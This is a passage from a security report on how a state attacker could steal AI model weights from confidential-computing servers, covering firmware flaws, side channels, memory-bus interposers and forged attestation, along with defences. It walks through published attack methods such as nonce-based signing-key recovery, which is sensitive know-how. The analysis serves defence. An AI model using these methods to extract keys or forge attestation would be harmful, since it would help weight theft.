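A host that can break SEV-SNP has two ways to get the weights.

One attack is to forge an attestation report. The attacker starts a malicious program on one of the laboratory's own servers and gives it the measurement of the approved release. The program then contacts the KMS as the real one would. The certificates, signature, measurement and chip identity are all correct, so the KMS sends the data key. The attacker can then decrypt a copy of the weights file without attacking the GPU. If the KMS relies on the enclave program to check the GPUs, the malicious program skips that step.

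The attacker can also let the approved program start normally and turn on debugging later. Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked could do this after attestation, without the virtual machine detecting it. The KMS would have received a report with debugging off, so checking that report does not protect against a later change.

While the model is loading, the attacker can find the data key and parts of the decrypted weights in the CVM's memory. If the program erases both after loading, the attacker's remaining route to the weights is through the GPU session keys and the driver.

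An attacker who already has the encrypted file needs to extract only the data key, which is 32 bytes long for AES-256. Erasing the key immediately after loading is therefore important. Even an attack that can only read memory or registers can be enough, and Skyfall, an AMD attack disclosed in the same week as Mior, recovered a disk-encryption key.

RMPocalypse, Fabricked and Mior corrupt the table during set-up, so an attacker who takes over a host that is already serving a model has to set up SEV-SNP again, which shuts down the CVMs on it. The server then has to request the data key a second time. A KMS that stays offline between planned loadings would not respond, and the laboratory would have a reason to inspect the machine. BreakFAST and Staleus do not attack the table's set-up, so they might not trigger this warning.

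### How long a server stays exposed

When AMD fixes a flaw in its processor firmware, it sends the fix to server makers, who build it into an update for each motherboard. The operator installs the update and restarts the servers, and the laboratory then has to configure its KMS to reject the old firmware. The fix described in AMD's *IOMMU Write Buffer Vulnerability* also requires an operating system update and a restart of every protected virtual machine.

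AMD and the researchers usually delay publication so that operators have time to do this:

| Attack | Fix available | Public | Head start for operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | July and October 2025 | January 2026 | About three to six months |
| RMPocalypse | Still incomplete at disclosure | October 13, 2025 | None for some operators |
| Fabricked | November 26 to December 15, 2025 | April 14, 2026 | 120 to 139 days |
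| Staleus | November 26 to December 15, 2025 | June 9, 2026 | 176 to 195 days |
| Mior | SEV firmware August 12, 2026; platform firmware planned for December | Mid-November 2026 | About three months, or none |

When RMPocalypse became public, Microsoft was still fixing the AMD servers in its confidential cloud service, and Supermicro, a large server maker, said its affected motherboards needed an update (The Hacker News, 2025). *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*, a customer notice from the German server maker Thomas-Krenn, lists four families of AMD server chips as affected.

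An operator's exposure to Mior depends on how it installs fixes. In its IOMMU notice, AMD offered a choice between SEV firmware and a full platform package. If either of Mior's two fixes is also enough on its own, a careful operator could have fixed the vulnerability in August, while one who waits for the motherboard update will still be exposed in December, weeks after the attack became public.

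The length of exposure also depends on when the attacker learned of the flaw. Let *t*ₛ be the day when the last server has the fix and the KMS refuses older firmware:

$$E_{\text{public}} = \max(0,\ t_s - t_{\text{publication}}), \qquad E_{\text{secret}} = t_s - t_{\text{discovery}}$$

Schlüter and colleagues reported Fabricked in August 2025, and AMD released the fix for Zen 5 servers on November 26. If an operator needed another 60 days to install it, the server stayed vulnerable until January 25, 2026. An attacker who learned of Fabricked from its publication in April would have been too late, but one who knew of it by the end of August, when the researchers did, would have had at least 147 days to use it.

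A state could have known about the flaw much earlier. The Zen 4 chip on which Schlüter and Shinde tested Staleus went on sale in November 2022, and AMD released the fix for that family in December 2025. If the flaw was present from the start, it went unpatched for about three years. The delay before publication may also do little to stop a state, because its analysts can compare the old and new firmware to see what AMD changed.

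Raising the minimum firmware version that the KMS accepts should work even against forged reports from Fabricked and Mior, because the attacker forges the measurement but does not steal the signing key. For Fabricked, AMD published the version numbers that reports from fixed servers must show, for both Zen 5 and older chips. The KMS cannot apply this check to a flaw that AMD does not yet know about.

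### Flaws that a state keeps secret

AMD and Intel treat flaws in their CVMs as bugs to find and fix. Their record partly supports this approach. Google's first review removed 10 flaws before TDX was fully released, and AMD had fixes ready months before Fabricked and Staleus became public. AMD (2026) also reported in February that internal and outside audits had found further flaws, including one in an on-chip debugging interface that AMD rated 8.7 out of 10 for severity. Each fix also deprives any state that had found the flaw independently of its use.

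But this process only deals with flaws that someone reports. A simple model shows how a state's stock of secret flaws builds up. If a state finds λ usable flaws per year and each one lasts *L* years before someone else finds it and servers receive the fix, the state holds λ*L* flaws on average. Treating discoveries as random and independent gives

$$P(\text{at least one usable flaw}) = 1 - e^{-\lambda L}$$

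| Flaws found per year (illustrative) | Years each one lasts | Average stock | Chance of having at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 98% |

Nobody outside intelligence services knows the real values. But overlapping teams at ETH Zurich published five ways to break SEV-SNP in about 13 months, and Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus each had only two or three authors. RAND assumes 100 people for an OC4 operation and 1,000 for an OC5 one. A leading cyber power that made SEV-SNP a priority would likely find at least one usable flaw every two years. There is less public evidence for TDX, but the November flaws suggest that more remain to be found.

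The model leaves out some of the state's difficulties. A flaw has to work on the processor and firmware that the laboratory uses, and the state still has to take over the host, sometimes including its boot firmware. For an OC4 operation, dedicated servers with tightly controlled firmware may make taking over the host harder than finding the flaw. An OC5 operation has the time and people to prepare both.

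AI could help both attackers and defenders find weaknesses faster. The weaknesses that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found in 2026 were in cryptography, so they are only indirect evidence about TEE firmware. But the documentation and open-source code that helped the ETH Zurich researchers would also help an automated search. A chip maker can run that search on its full source code before a product ships, while most attackers have to work from the released firmware. A state that has stolen the source code can search it too, and can keep any weaknesses it finds secret.

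Running the model and the KMS on different vendors' hardware would reduce the damage from a single secret flaw. If the model runs on AMD and the KMS on Intel, an attacker who can read an AMD CVM still cannot break into the KMS and take the keys for every other model. The model on the AMD server is still exposed, because the attacker can read its memory or use a forged AMD report to obtain its key.

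## Estimating what side channels leak

Mior and Fabricked broke the isolation around a CVM. A side channel can leak secrets even while the isolation holds, because the attacker infers them from traces a program leaves as it runs, such as timing, power use and memory access patterns. Chip makers leave most of the defence against side channels to their customers, so a laboratory has to estimate for itself how much an attacker could learn and how fast.

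### How an attacker observes a protected program

In speculative execution, a processor guesses which instructions a program will need next and runs them early. When a guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work can still change the contents of the caches or the time later instructions take. An attacker who measures those changes can sometimes recover the secret data itself, byte by byte.

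A hostile host can also run a CVM almost one instruction at a time, because it controls the timer interrupts that pause the CVM and can set them to a very short interval. At each pause, the host can record how long the instruction took or which page of memory it used. Researchers have built tools for this, including SGX-Step for Intel's enclaves and SEV-Step for AMD's CVMs, and an attack called TDXdown did the same to Intel's TDX.

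According to AMD, TDXRay traces which pages and smaller blocks of memory a TDX machine uses. By monitoring the program that splits text into tokens, TDXRay reconstructed the prompts that users had sent to a language model, but it did not recover the model's weights.

On machines with deterministic memory encryption, a host that can read the ciphertext can tell when a program writes the same value twice to the same address.

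A chip's power draw and electromagnetic emissions also depend on the data it processes. A host may be able to read the processor's built-in power meter, while someone at the server can take finer measurements with a probe. The PowerHooK attack makes an AMD processor speculatively repeat a piece of a CVM's code, which lets the attacker filter the noise out of coarse power readings. AMD acknowledges that the method can extract bytes of an AES key.

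### Why keys are the main target

The time needed to extract a secret is its size divided by the leak rate:

$$t = \frac{\text{size of the secret}}{\text{leak rate}}$$

A trillion one-byte weights are 8 × 10¹² bits, and an AES-256 key is 256 bits.

| Leak rate | 256-bit key | A trillion one-byte weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per second | About 4 minutes | About 250,000 years |
| 5.47 bytes per second | 6 seconds | About 5,800 years |
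| 1 megabyte per second | Well under a second | 12 days |

The middle rate comes from a real attack described in 凤凰网's *快更新！AMD警告新漏洞18分钟读取密码文件* (2026), a Chinese news report. Two MIT researchers used speculative execution to read the protected memory of a Linux system on an AMD desktop chip at 5.47 bytes per second with 91.97% accuracy. If that accuracy applies to each byte and the errors are independent, a single reading of a 32-byte key would be entirely correct only about 7% of the time. The attacker would have to read the key several times and compare the results, which would still take at most a minute or two. The chip was not running a TEE, so the rate is only a rough guide to what a hostile host could achieve.

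An attacker could steal the weights faster by reading different parts of the same model on many servers. With 1,000 servers, the theft would take about six years instead of 5,800, which a patient OC5 operation could manage. But the attacker would have to control all 1,000 hosts unnoticed for that whole time. The weights would also have to stay in CPU memory, whereas the weights of a model in service are kept in GPU memory.

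Stealing the decryption key through a side channel is much easier than stealing the weights themselves, so most side channels matter because of the keys they reveal. The attacker also needs the encrypted weights file.

The key may also be in memory only briefly. Suppose loading the model takes 36 seconds, the slower of the earlier estimates for eight GPUs, and the program then erases the data key. A leak of one bit per second would reveal at most 36 bits and leave 2²²⁰ possible keys. However, the host can pause the CVM to gain time, or restart it and collect another 36 bits. Eight loads would be enough to leak the whole key if the attacker could resume each time where the previous load ended. A KMS that stays offline between planned loads would block the repeated key requests that these restarts require.

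Erasing the data key does not protect the GPU session keys, which encrypt the weights as they pass through the bounce buffer. On Blackwell, at least with the August 2025 software, the same session keys may stay in use for weeks. An attacker who had recorded the encrypted weights during loading could extract a 256-bit session key in about 11 days, even at one bit per hour, and then decrypt the recording. Restarting the CVM creates new keys but also sends the weights through the buffer again. The laboratory would need a driver that can replace the keys after loading and erase every trace of the old ones.

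### Foreshadow and Skyfall

In 2018, researchers used speculative execution in an attack called Foreshadow to steal the key that Intel's own SGX enclave uses to sign attestation reports. SGX normally returns meaningless data when outside software tries to read an enclave. The researchers marked the enclave's memory page as absent, and the processor then briefly used whatever copy of the data it found in its fastest cache.

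Intel released microcode that clears the cache when the processor leaves an enclave, and issued new attestation keys to updated machines. An attacker with a stolen attestation key can forge reports and request every model key that the KMS would release to that machine, whereas a stolen data key exposes one model.

Skyfall, which a team from ETH Zurich and Google published in November 2026, also takes data from the processor's fastest cache. It builds on transient scheduler attacks, a group of AMD flaws that leak data through the timing of instructions. AMD discovered several of these flaws itself, according to MiTAC Computing's *Security Center*, which lists AMD's notice about them under July 8, 2025.

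The cache can hold data in any of several slots. To save time, the processor predicts the slot from a "micro-tag", a short hash of the data's address, and checks the full address afterwards. Different addresses can share a micro-tag. Earlier attacks used tags computed from virtual addresses, the ones ordinary programs use. *SKYFALL*, the team's own account, explains that AMD chips also compute tags from physical addresses and from addresses internal to the CPU. An attacker can therefore choose a virtual address whose tag matches that of protected data, and the processor briefly selects the wrong slot.

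The hypervisor puts a CVM's secrets in the cache by deliberately making the CVM fail to start. By then the processor has cached part of the CVM's saved state, and it skips the usual clean-up. The Hacker News reports that the team recovered the contents of the CVM's registers, the small stores that hold the numbers a processor is working on. They also recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine.

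The researchers made the second test easier by changing the CVM's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. A real attacker could not change the kernel without changing the measurement. They say the hypervisor could instead use SEV-Step to advance the CVM until the key appears. This is plausible because SEV-Step already exists, but they did not demonstrate it. Skyfall's ability to read the CVM's main memory is much more limited.

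The program that decrypts model weights faces the same danger as the disk-encryption software, because the processor needs the key during decryption. An attacker must control the hypervisor but, unlike with Mior, not the boot firmware. AMD lists a microcode fix dated August 12 and planned to give server makers a firmware package in November. Skyfall partly exploited gaps in the fixes for the earlier scheduler attacks, so a server with every fix available in July 2025 could still have been vulnerable a year later.

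### Recovering a model without its key

Researchers have also tried to recover models directly. Yuan, Liu and colleagues, in *HyperTheft*, a 2024 paper, used repeated ciphertexts to build working substitutes for models protected by AMD's CVMs. Their attack doesn't recover the original weights. It works roughly as follows:

1. The attacker trains small models on other tasks and records the pattern of repeated ciphertexts that each one produces.
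2. The attacker trains a generator, a neural network that takes such a pattern and outputs weights for a new model able to do the same task.
3. The host records the pattern from one run of the protected model, and the generator produces a substitute.

The attacker needs to know only the general kind of input, such as photographs, and whether the model classifies inputs or predicts a number. The researchers generated more than 8,000 sets of weights and report test accuracy of 77 to 97%. The task was often only to tell two classes apart, where guessing gives 50%. For ten classes of photographs, a single substitute for a ResNet, a common image classifier, reached 68 to 73%. A vote among 21 substitutes raised this to 91 to 94%, about as good as the original.

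These results are weaker evidence about real CVMs than the accuracy suggests. SEV-Step did not yet work with the firmware the researchers needed, so they simulated the traces for every model that ran entirely inside the TEE. For the Vision Transformer, a larger model, they recovered only the attention layers' weights and assumed the rest of the model was public.

Other researchers have targeted a model's architecture, meaning the number, type and size of its layers. In *DNN Latency Sequencing*, Park, Kong and colleagues (2026) single-stepped randomly generated models inside SGX and timed each instruction. They recovered the architecture with 93.6 to 97.3% accuracy, depending on which of three machine learning libraries ran the model. The attack requires control of the operating system and a copy of the program that runs the model, but not physical access. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and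 colleagues (2025) extracted similar design settings from an Edge TPU, a small Google accelerator. The architecture alone is not enough to run the model, but it can help with a later attack on the weights.

Some attacks do recover weights. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes one that uses memory accesses inside SGX. An activation function is a simple step that a neural network applies to each layer's result, and some libraries access different memory depending on the number they are processing. The researchers used those accesses to work out the weights and biases. *Hermes Attack* (2020) describes copying models from unencrypted PCIe traffic without losing accuracy. NVIDIA's confidential mode encrypts that traffic, so the attack would now need the session keys.

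### Why power measurements struggle with large models

Someone with a probe at the server could try correlation power analysis, a standard way to extract cryptographic keys. A neural network multiplies each input *x* by a weight *w* and adds the product to a running total *z*:

$$z_{i+1} = w_i x_i + z_i$$

The attacker records traces, which are measurements of the power use or emissions of many runs with known inputs. For every possible value of the first weight, the attacker predicts how the traces should vary, then keeps the value whose prediction fits them best. The attacker repeats this for the next weight, and eventually for the next layer.

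Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, tested this method in a simulation that favoured the attacker, who knew the model's architecture and had noise-free traces. They counted how many traces the attacker needed to build a copy as accurate as the original.

| Target | Layers | Weights | Noise-free traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES key | – | – | Fewer than 10 |
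| Small image classifier | 8 | About 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million | 200,000 were not enough |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have almost the same number of weights, so ResNet-18 is harder to copy mainly because it is deeper. Deeper layers receive less varied data, which makes it harder to tell one candidate weight from another. Rounding also hides small differences, because adding either of two slightly different products to a large running total can give exactly the same result. Computing for the ResNet-18 attack cost more than $5,000 and did not produce a full copy.

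Realistic noise made the attack far harder, and recovering the first layer alone took more than ten million traces. A state could still collect that many. If each token gave one trace, a server producing 1,000 tokens per second would supply ten million in under three hours. But the attacker would also have to know the input behind each trace, which is harder on a busy GPU because it processes many users' requests at once.

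The simulation also showed that a copy can work well without being exact, which helps attackers. The errors in the simulation were often tiny differences that later rounding removed. Yuan and colleagues had warned that one to five wrong weights among about ten million can ruin a model, but that figure comes from attacks that deliberately change the most damaging weights. An attacker can also keep the first few recovered layers and retrain the rest, which took less training data than starting from scratch.

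### What has been shown at frontier scale

No published side-channel attack has recovered a frontier-sized model. Qaiss and colleagues knew of no attack that had extracted every layer of a realistic trained model, even from an edge device such as the small computer in a camera or drone. Earlier electromagnetic attacks on GPUs recovered only a few weights, usually from the first layers of small models. A model with a trillion weights is about 90,000 times the size of ResNet-18, a small image-recognition model.

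HyperTheft and the SGX attacks also worked on models that ran on the CPU. When a GPU does the arithmetic, the intermediate results stay in the GPU's memory, where the host can't compare ciphertexts or single-step the program. The host would mainly see the commands and transfers between the CPU and GPU, which may reveal something about the model's architecture.

The attack that comes closest to frontier scale exploits a design flaw rather than a side channel. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) examines designs that leave most of a language model scrambled on an unprotected GPU and keep the secrets for unscrambling it in a TEE. Because the designs reuse those secrets, an attacker can work them out. Recovering one layer's secrets took about six minutes for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, so all 32 layers would take a little over three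 hours at that speed. The attack also scaled to models with 405 billion weights. A laboratory can avoid this flaw by keeping the whole model inside the protected CPU and GPU.

A state may have better methods than those in the literature, particularly for reading emissions from data-centre GPUs. But copying the weights directly would require an improvement of several orders of magnitude on the published results, whereas researchers have already demonstrated the techniques needed to extract a key.

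### What the defences leave open

Code that runs in constant time and accesses the same memory addresses whatever the secret is protects keys well against timing and single-stepping attacks. Laboratories should require it for all the cryptography in the enclave program. It does not stop Foreshadow or Skyfall, which read the data itself, and it does not hide repeated ciphertexts. Yuan and colleagues point out that modern neural networks already run mostly in constant time, yet HyperTheft still found a usable pattern in the ciphertexts.

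AMD's ciphertext hiding option blocks HyperTheft's software route, and Park and colleagues note that a microcode patch can also mitigate one of the tools it used. The laboratory has to configure its KMS to reject machines with ciphertext hiding turned off. The option does not stop an interposer from reading the same ciphertext on the wires, and it does not protect against Skyfall, because the cache holds data the processor has already decrypted.

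Turning off power meters and performance counters removes the attacker's easiest source of measurements. AMD said in response to PowerHooK that the attack needs RAPL, the interface to the processor's power meter, and that SEV-SNP has a supported configuration that addresses it. On Intel machines, recent microcode obscures the readings when SGX is on. The host controls many of these settings, so the KMS should check them before releasing a key wherever the attestation report includes them. These measures do not stop an attacker from taking measurements with an external probe.

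A dedicated machine keeps out other customers, who might otherwise spy through shared caches. It does not stop an attacker who controls the hypervisor, as in Skyfall, unless the laboratory runs the host itself. Programs inside one virtual machine can also leak data to each other. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) describes three such flaws in AMD's Zen 5 server chips. Customers have to fix them by updating the operating system and then stopping and restarting the virtual machine. A laboratory should therefore separate the code that reads users' requests from any process that holds a key.

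## Protecting the servers against physical tampering

Ciphertext hiding and firmware updates limit what a hostile host can do through software, but they do not protect the wires between the processor and its memory modules. Someone who can open the server can attach equipment to those wires, and Intel and AMD exclude such attacks from their security guarantees.

The equipment for physical attacks used to be expensive. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019), Lee, Jung and colleagues recorded the memory traffic of an Intel SGX processor while it ran a spell checker and a data cache. One uninterrupted run leaked most of the sensitive data. Such a set-up reportedly cost about $170,000, and companies that relied on TEEs argued that physical attacks needed a laboratory. Five attacks published between December 2024 and September 2026 undermined that argument, because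 each needed less than $1,000 of equipment.

### BadRAM: a memory module that misreports its size

Every memory module has a small chip that tells the processor how much memory the module holds. In BadRAM (2024), researchers from KU Leuven, Lübeck and Birmingham changed that information so that the module appeared larger than it was. The processor then used addresses with no memory behind them, and the module responded with memory that already had another address. If the module really holds *S* bytes and claims twice that,

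$$\text{address } a \quad\text{and}\quad \text{address } a + S \quad\text{reach the same memory}$$

This is called aliasing. AMD's ownership table might record that address *a* belongs to a CVM and block the host from writing there. But the host can still change the CVM's memory by writing to *a* + *S*, which the table treats as a separate page. Oswald, one of the researchers, explains in The Record's *BadRAM* that AMD's whole design assumes aliasing never happens.

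BadRAM broke SEV-SNP's attestation by altering the chip that stores a memory module's specifications, using equipment that SecurityWeek prices at $10. The attacker needs physical access to the module once and control of the host afterwards. Some manufacturers leave the chip unlocked, so software alone may be able to change it.

AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* rates the flaw's severity 5.3 out of 10. AMD added a check for memory aliases when the server starts, as Intel's TDX and current SGX already did.

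### Battering RAM and WireTap: circuits on the memory wires

A check at start-up finds only the aliases that exist at that moment. Battering RAM, an attack that researchers from KU Leuven and Birmingham published in 2025, uses an interposer that behaves normally during start-up and creates aliases later. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack got past both Intel's and AMD's checks.

The interposer cost about $50 and worked on DDR4, the older of the two memory types in current servers. On Intel machines, the team could read and write any memory that SGX protects. SGX uses one memory key for all the enclaves on a processor, so an attacker's enclave can decrypt another enclave's data. The attack did not break TDX, which gives each CVM its own key.

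WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes memory traffic. It exploits the deterministic memory encryption described earlier. The attacker builds a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to known values, then looks up the ciphertexts that a protected program produces. Intel (2025) confirms that both attacks can reach SGX attestation keys. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the two teams' interposers at $50 to $1,000.

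A dictionary works only when the data has few possible values. Cryptographic programs often choose from small tables, so their keys are vulnerable. Model weights are much harder to read this way because a 16-byte block of one-byte weights has 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many to list. WireTap therefore threatens weights mainly through the keys that protect them, as most side channels do.

According to SecurityWeek, the Battering RAM team believes that no software or firmware update can fix the weakness. Intel pointed customers to cryptographic integrity, an optional TDX mode on newer Xeon processors that adds a check code to each block of memory. This mode can help against aliasing but does not stop eavesdropping. Both attacks applied to Intel's third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4, so for about four weeks operators could still hope that newer machines with faster DDR5 memory were safe.

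### TEE.fail: forging Intel's attestation

In October 2025, the WireTap researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that works on DDR5 memory. The poster *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer built for under $1,000, mostly from second-hand equipment, and tested on fifth-generation Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. Intel lists its fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 chips as affected too.

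The interposer has access to only part of the server's memory, so the attacker must also control the operating system, which determines where data goes and when the protected program runs. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes three minutes.

The researchers attacked the program that signs Intel's attestation evidence. For each signature, the program generates a secret one-time number *k* and uses it in an elliptic-curve calculation. It processes *k* a few bits at a time, using each group of bits to select an entry to fetch from a small table. A four-bit group selects one of 16 entries. The interposer records the ciphertext of the fetched entry, and the dictionary shows which entry it was. Repeating this for every group of bits reveals all of *k*.

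Anyone who knows *k* can calculate the private key *d* from the signature:

$$d = \frac{s\,k - h}{r} \pmod n$$

Here *r* and *s* are the two halves of the signature, *h* is the hash of the signed message and *n* is a constant of the curve. Anyone who has the signed message can get everything on the right except *k*, so a single signature was enough.

The stolen key was the machine's provisioning key. Intel certifies one for each machine, and an enclave written by Intel uses it to certify the attestation key. With the provisioning key, the researchers could certify attestation keys they had made themselves and sign any SGX or TDX report on an ordinary computer. Intel's service gave the original machine its best rating, "UpToDate", so a KMS that requires current firmware would have accepted the forged reports.

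#### Passing NVIDIA's checks without a TEE

On a confidential GPU server, the verifier relies on the software in the CVM to show that the GPU is attached to that machine. A forged CPU report removes this assurance, because the software it describes may not be running.

Chuang and colleagues combined a forged TDX report with a genuine NVIDIA report from a GPU in a different computer, and both passed verification. They demonstrated this on a service for programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, both built with dstack, a toolkit for running software in TDX. The workloads ran without any TEE protection, while the attestation indicated a protected CPU and GPU.

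If a laboratory's KMS accepted the same combination, it would send the data key to a machine whose owner can read everything on it.

The forged report in TEE.fail matters when the KMS selects where to send the key. It does not expose weights already loaded elsewhere, in a genuine GPU under an uncompromised CVM. TEE.fail borrowed a real GPU report, and it did not read weights out of a GPU, touch the HBM, break the encryption on PCIe or steal a key from NVIDIA's hardware.

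#### Keys stolen without forging a report

The team also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose nodes share one master key inside SGX. They extracted a node's private key from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key, so protecting the Intel enclaves that sign reports would not have stopped this attack. A laboratory's KMS in a TEE has a similar weakness, since one server may hold the key that unwraps every model's data key.

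The researchers recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, running inside a CVM on AMD's Zen 5. The machine had ciphertext hiding, and OpenSSL's code was constant-time, but neither defence stops an interposer from seeing repeated ciphertexts.

The blockchain networks that the team examined often accept any machine with a valid report, so an attacker can use a key extracted from a server at home. A KMS with an inventory of the laboratory's chips would reject reports signed with that key. But if a bribed technician attaches the interposer to one of the laboratory's own servers, the stolen key belongs to a chip in the inventory, so the KMS accepts the forged reports.

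### DDRop: making writes disappear

TEE.fail's equipment was bulky and required the memory to be slowed down, which an operator might notice. In September 2026, De Meulemeester and colleagues presented DDRop, a compact interposer that runs at full DDR5 speed and takes minutes to install. The parts cost $159 per system when the team built ten, excluding labour and development. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes it as the first active interposer attack on DDR5, meaning it changes what happens in memory rather than just recording it.

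Battering RAM's aliasing is impractical on DDR5 because of how DDR5 handles addresses. DDRop discards writes instead. It makes a command look faulty so that the memory module rejects it, and it suppresses the error signal that would have warned the processor. The old data stays in place and decrypts correctly because the encryption does not check whether data is current. The attacker does not need to break the encryption or find a bug in the victim's software.

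#### From a lost write to control of memory

For each CVM, Intel's TDX software keeps an encrypted table that translates the CVM's addresses into physical memory locations. When the software adds a page to that table, it first clears the page by writing empty entries. If DDRop drops those writes, any data the attacker left there earlier remains and works as a valid part of the table. The attacker's own CVM can then reach any location in the server's memory. The researchers report that this step succeeds every time.

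They used it in two ways. In the first, they switched a victim's CVM to debug mode. The attacker's CVM has a different memory key, so whatever it writes over the victim's settings decrypts to random noise. The debug setting is a single bit, which noise turns on half the time. If attempts are independent, the chance of success within *n* attempts is

$$P = 1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

Two attempts give a 75% chance of turning on debug mode, and ten give 99.9%. Once debug mode is on, the host can copy the victim's memory as plaintext and then put the original ciphertext back. The victim keeps running and its attestation status does not change.

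On a model server, this could let an attacker reach the GPU's weights through the session keys or the driver, as described earlier. De Meulemeester and colleagues did not test this on a GPU.

In the other attack, they forged a measurement. The attacker starts a malicious CVM and overwrites its recorded measurement with that of an approved program. This doesn't depend on chance, because the record is encrypted under a key that the attacker's CVM already uses. TDX then signs a valid report containing the false measurement. On one of the laboratory's own servers, that report would be enough to obtain the data key from the KMS.

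#### What Intel's stronger mode prevents

The researchers demonstrated the debug attack in TDX's default mode, logical integrity. Cryptographic integrity would prevent tampering between CVMs with different keys, because noise that one CVM writes would fail the other's check. It would not prevent an attacker from forging a measurement, because that attack changes only the record of the attacker's own CVM.

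Turning the mode on therefore protects a running model better but leaves the release of the key exposed. Protecting the key release would require keeping the KMS offline or inspecting the server before each release.

DDRop also works on Intel's current SGX and on SEV-SNP, where it can make a protected program continue with old data. The forged attestation was specific to TDX.

| Attack | Principle | Equipment | Physical access | Systems broken | Result |
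|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, 2024 | A module claims to be larger than it is, giving one location two addresses | About $10 | One change to a memory module, or none if the module is unlocked | SEV-SNP | Attestation broken. AMD added a start-up check |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | An interposer creates such double addresses after start-up | About $50 | Interposer on a DDR4 module | SGX and SEV-SNP | Any SGX memory read or changed |
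| WireTap, 2025 | An interposer matches repeated ciphertexts to known values | Up to $1,000 | Interposer on a DDR4 module | SGX | Attestation key stolen |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | The same, on DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Interposer and bulky recording equipment | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP | Intel reports forged, and signing keys taken from an AMD CVM |
| DDRop, September 2026 | An interposer drops writes, so old data stays | $159 | One brief visit | TDX, SGX and SEV-SNP | On TDX, victim's memory read and measurements forged |

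All five also require control of the host's software, at least in their usual form.

### Who can reach the server

The falling price matters less to a state than to a hobbyist, since an OC4 operation with $10 million could have paid $170,000 for equipment in 2019. It helps a state more that the device is now small, runs at normal speed and takes little skill to install. A recruited technician can install it without understanding it, and after that visit the attack runs entirely through software. The DDRop team has also published its designs, which saves others most of the development work.

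AMD and Intel responded to TEE.fail by saying physical attacks are out of scope. The researchers reply that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose staff can open the servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues list three ways to get access: insiders such as technicians and contractors, tampering while hardware is in transit, and legal compulsion. KU Leuven (2025) also mentions maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance.

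The chip makers are entitled to exclude physical attacks from what their products cover, and they have published these limits. But the exclusion leaves whoever runs the building to prevent those attacks. That may be acceptable for a bank that trusts its cloud provider's guards. A laboratory seeking SL4 or SL5, however, has to plan for an attacker who can bribe a technician or serve a court order on the provider.

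Legal compulsion is the hardest of the three to guard against. A government with jurisdiction over the data centre can order the provider to let it in, and the law may forbid the provider from telling the laboratory. A laboratory can reduce this risk by choosing where its weights are stored, but chip features do not help much.

### Attacks on the processor and its package

An interposer works outside the processor. TEE designers usually assume, as Lee and colleagues did, that nobody can attack the inside of the processor package. A GPU such as the H100 keeps unencrypted weights in HBM inside the package, so their security depends on that assumption.

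Some attacks on the processor do not require opening the chip package. In 2021, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin made the AMD Secure Processor run their code by briefly disturbing the supply voltage of AMD server chips at a chosen moment. They extracted the secrets used to derive attestation keys on the first three Zen generations. The flaw that AMD disclosed in August 2026, and fixed even though it treats physical attacks as out of scope, could also let an attacker run code on the Secure Processor. Control of this processor is at least as serious as a stolen attestation key. AMD had released fixes for its main server chips in November and December 2025, and it specifies an indicator that a KMS can check to identify updated machines.

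Other attacks require opening the chip's package, as chip makers do to find manufacturing faults. Their laboratories thin the silicon from the back and use infrared light to watch circuits switch, or cut and reconnect individual wires with an ion beam. In 2017, researchers at the Berlin university used a similar optical method to read decrypted data from a programmable chip made by Xilinx, which AMD later bought.

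AMD evidently takes the threat seriously for some products. Amir (2026) reports in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that the company is building protection for the back of the chip into the silicon. The article shows a Versal Gen 2, a programmable chip from the former Xilinx range, not a server CPU or an AI accelerator.

Reading weights from HBM this way would be much harder than reading a key. The memory connects to the GPU through thousands of tiny wires inside the package, including 5,120 for data on an H100. The attacker would have to expose these wires without breaking the GPU, then keep the GPU cool while it runs at hundreds of watts. Server chips also have far smaller transistors than the 2017 target, so one spot of light covers many of them. NVIDIA considers such probing highly impractical, and these obstacles make that view reasonable for criminal attackers.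 But a state has the same equipment as a chip maker and years to practise on GPUs it has bought, and there is little public evidence about how far it could get.

A GPU carried out of the building contains no weights, because HBM loses its contents soon after the power goes off. But the secrets fused into a chip remain. A state that steals a CPU, or intercepts one on its way to be repaired, can spend months extracting those secrets and then use them to sign attestation reports as that chip. A laboratory should therefore delete a chip from the KMS's inventory before it leaves the building, even if the chip is broken.

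### Memory with integrity and freshness

The most thorough remedy for interposers is to restore the protections of early SGX. Its counters would stop the dictionary attacks, its check codes would detect altered data, and its integrity tree would detect old data substituted for current data. Together, these would stop the five attacks from reading or changing protected memory unnoticed. They would not hide which addresses a program uses, a leak that Lee and colleagues exploited in 2019.

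Existing servers can't get this protection through an update. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no microcode change can replace the memory encryption engine. They expect interposers to remain a threat for the foreseeable future.

Another solution would be to move all the memory into the processor package, which would leave no exposed wires. But this would limit how much memory a server can have and make a failed module impossible to replace. Accelerator makers already accept that trade-off for HBM.

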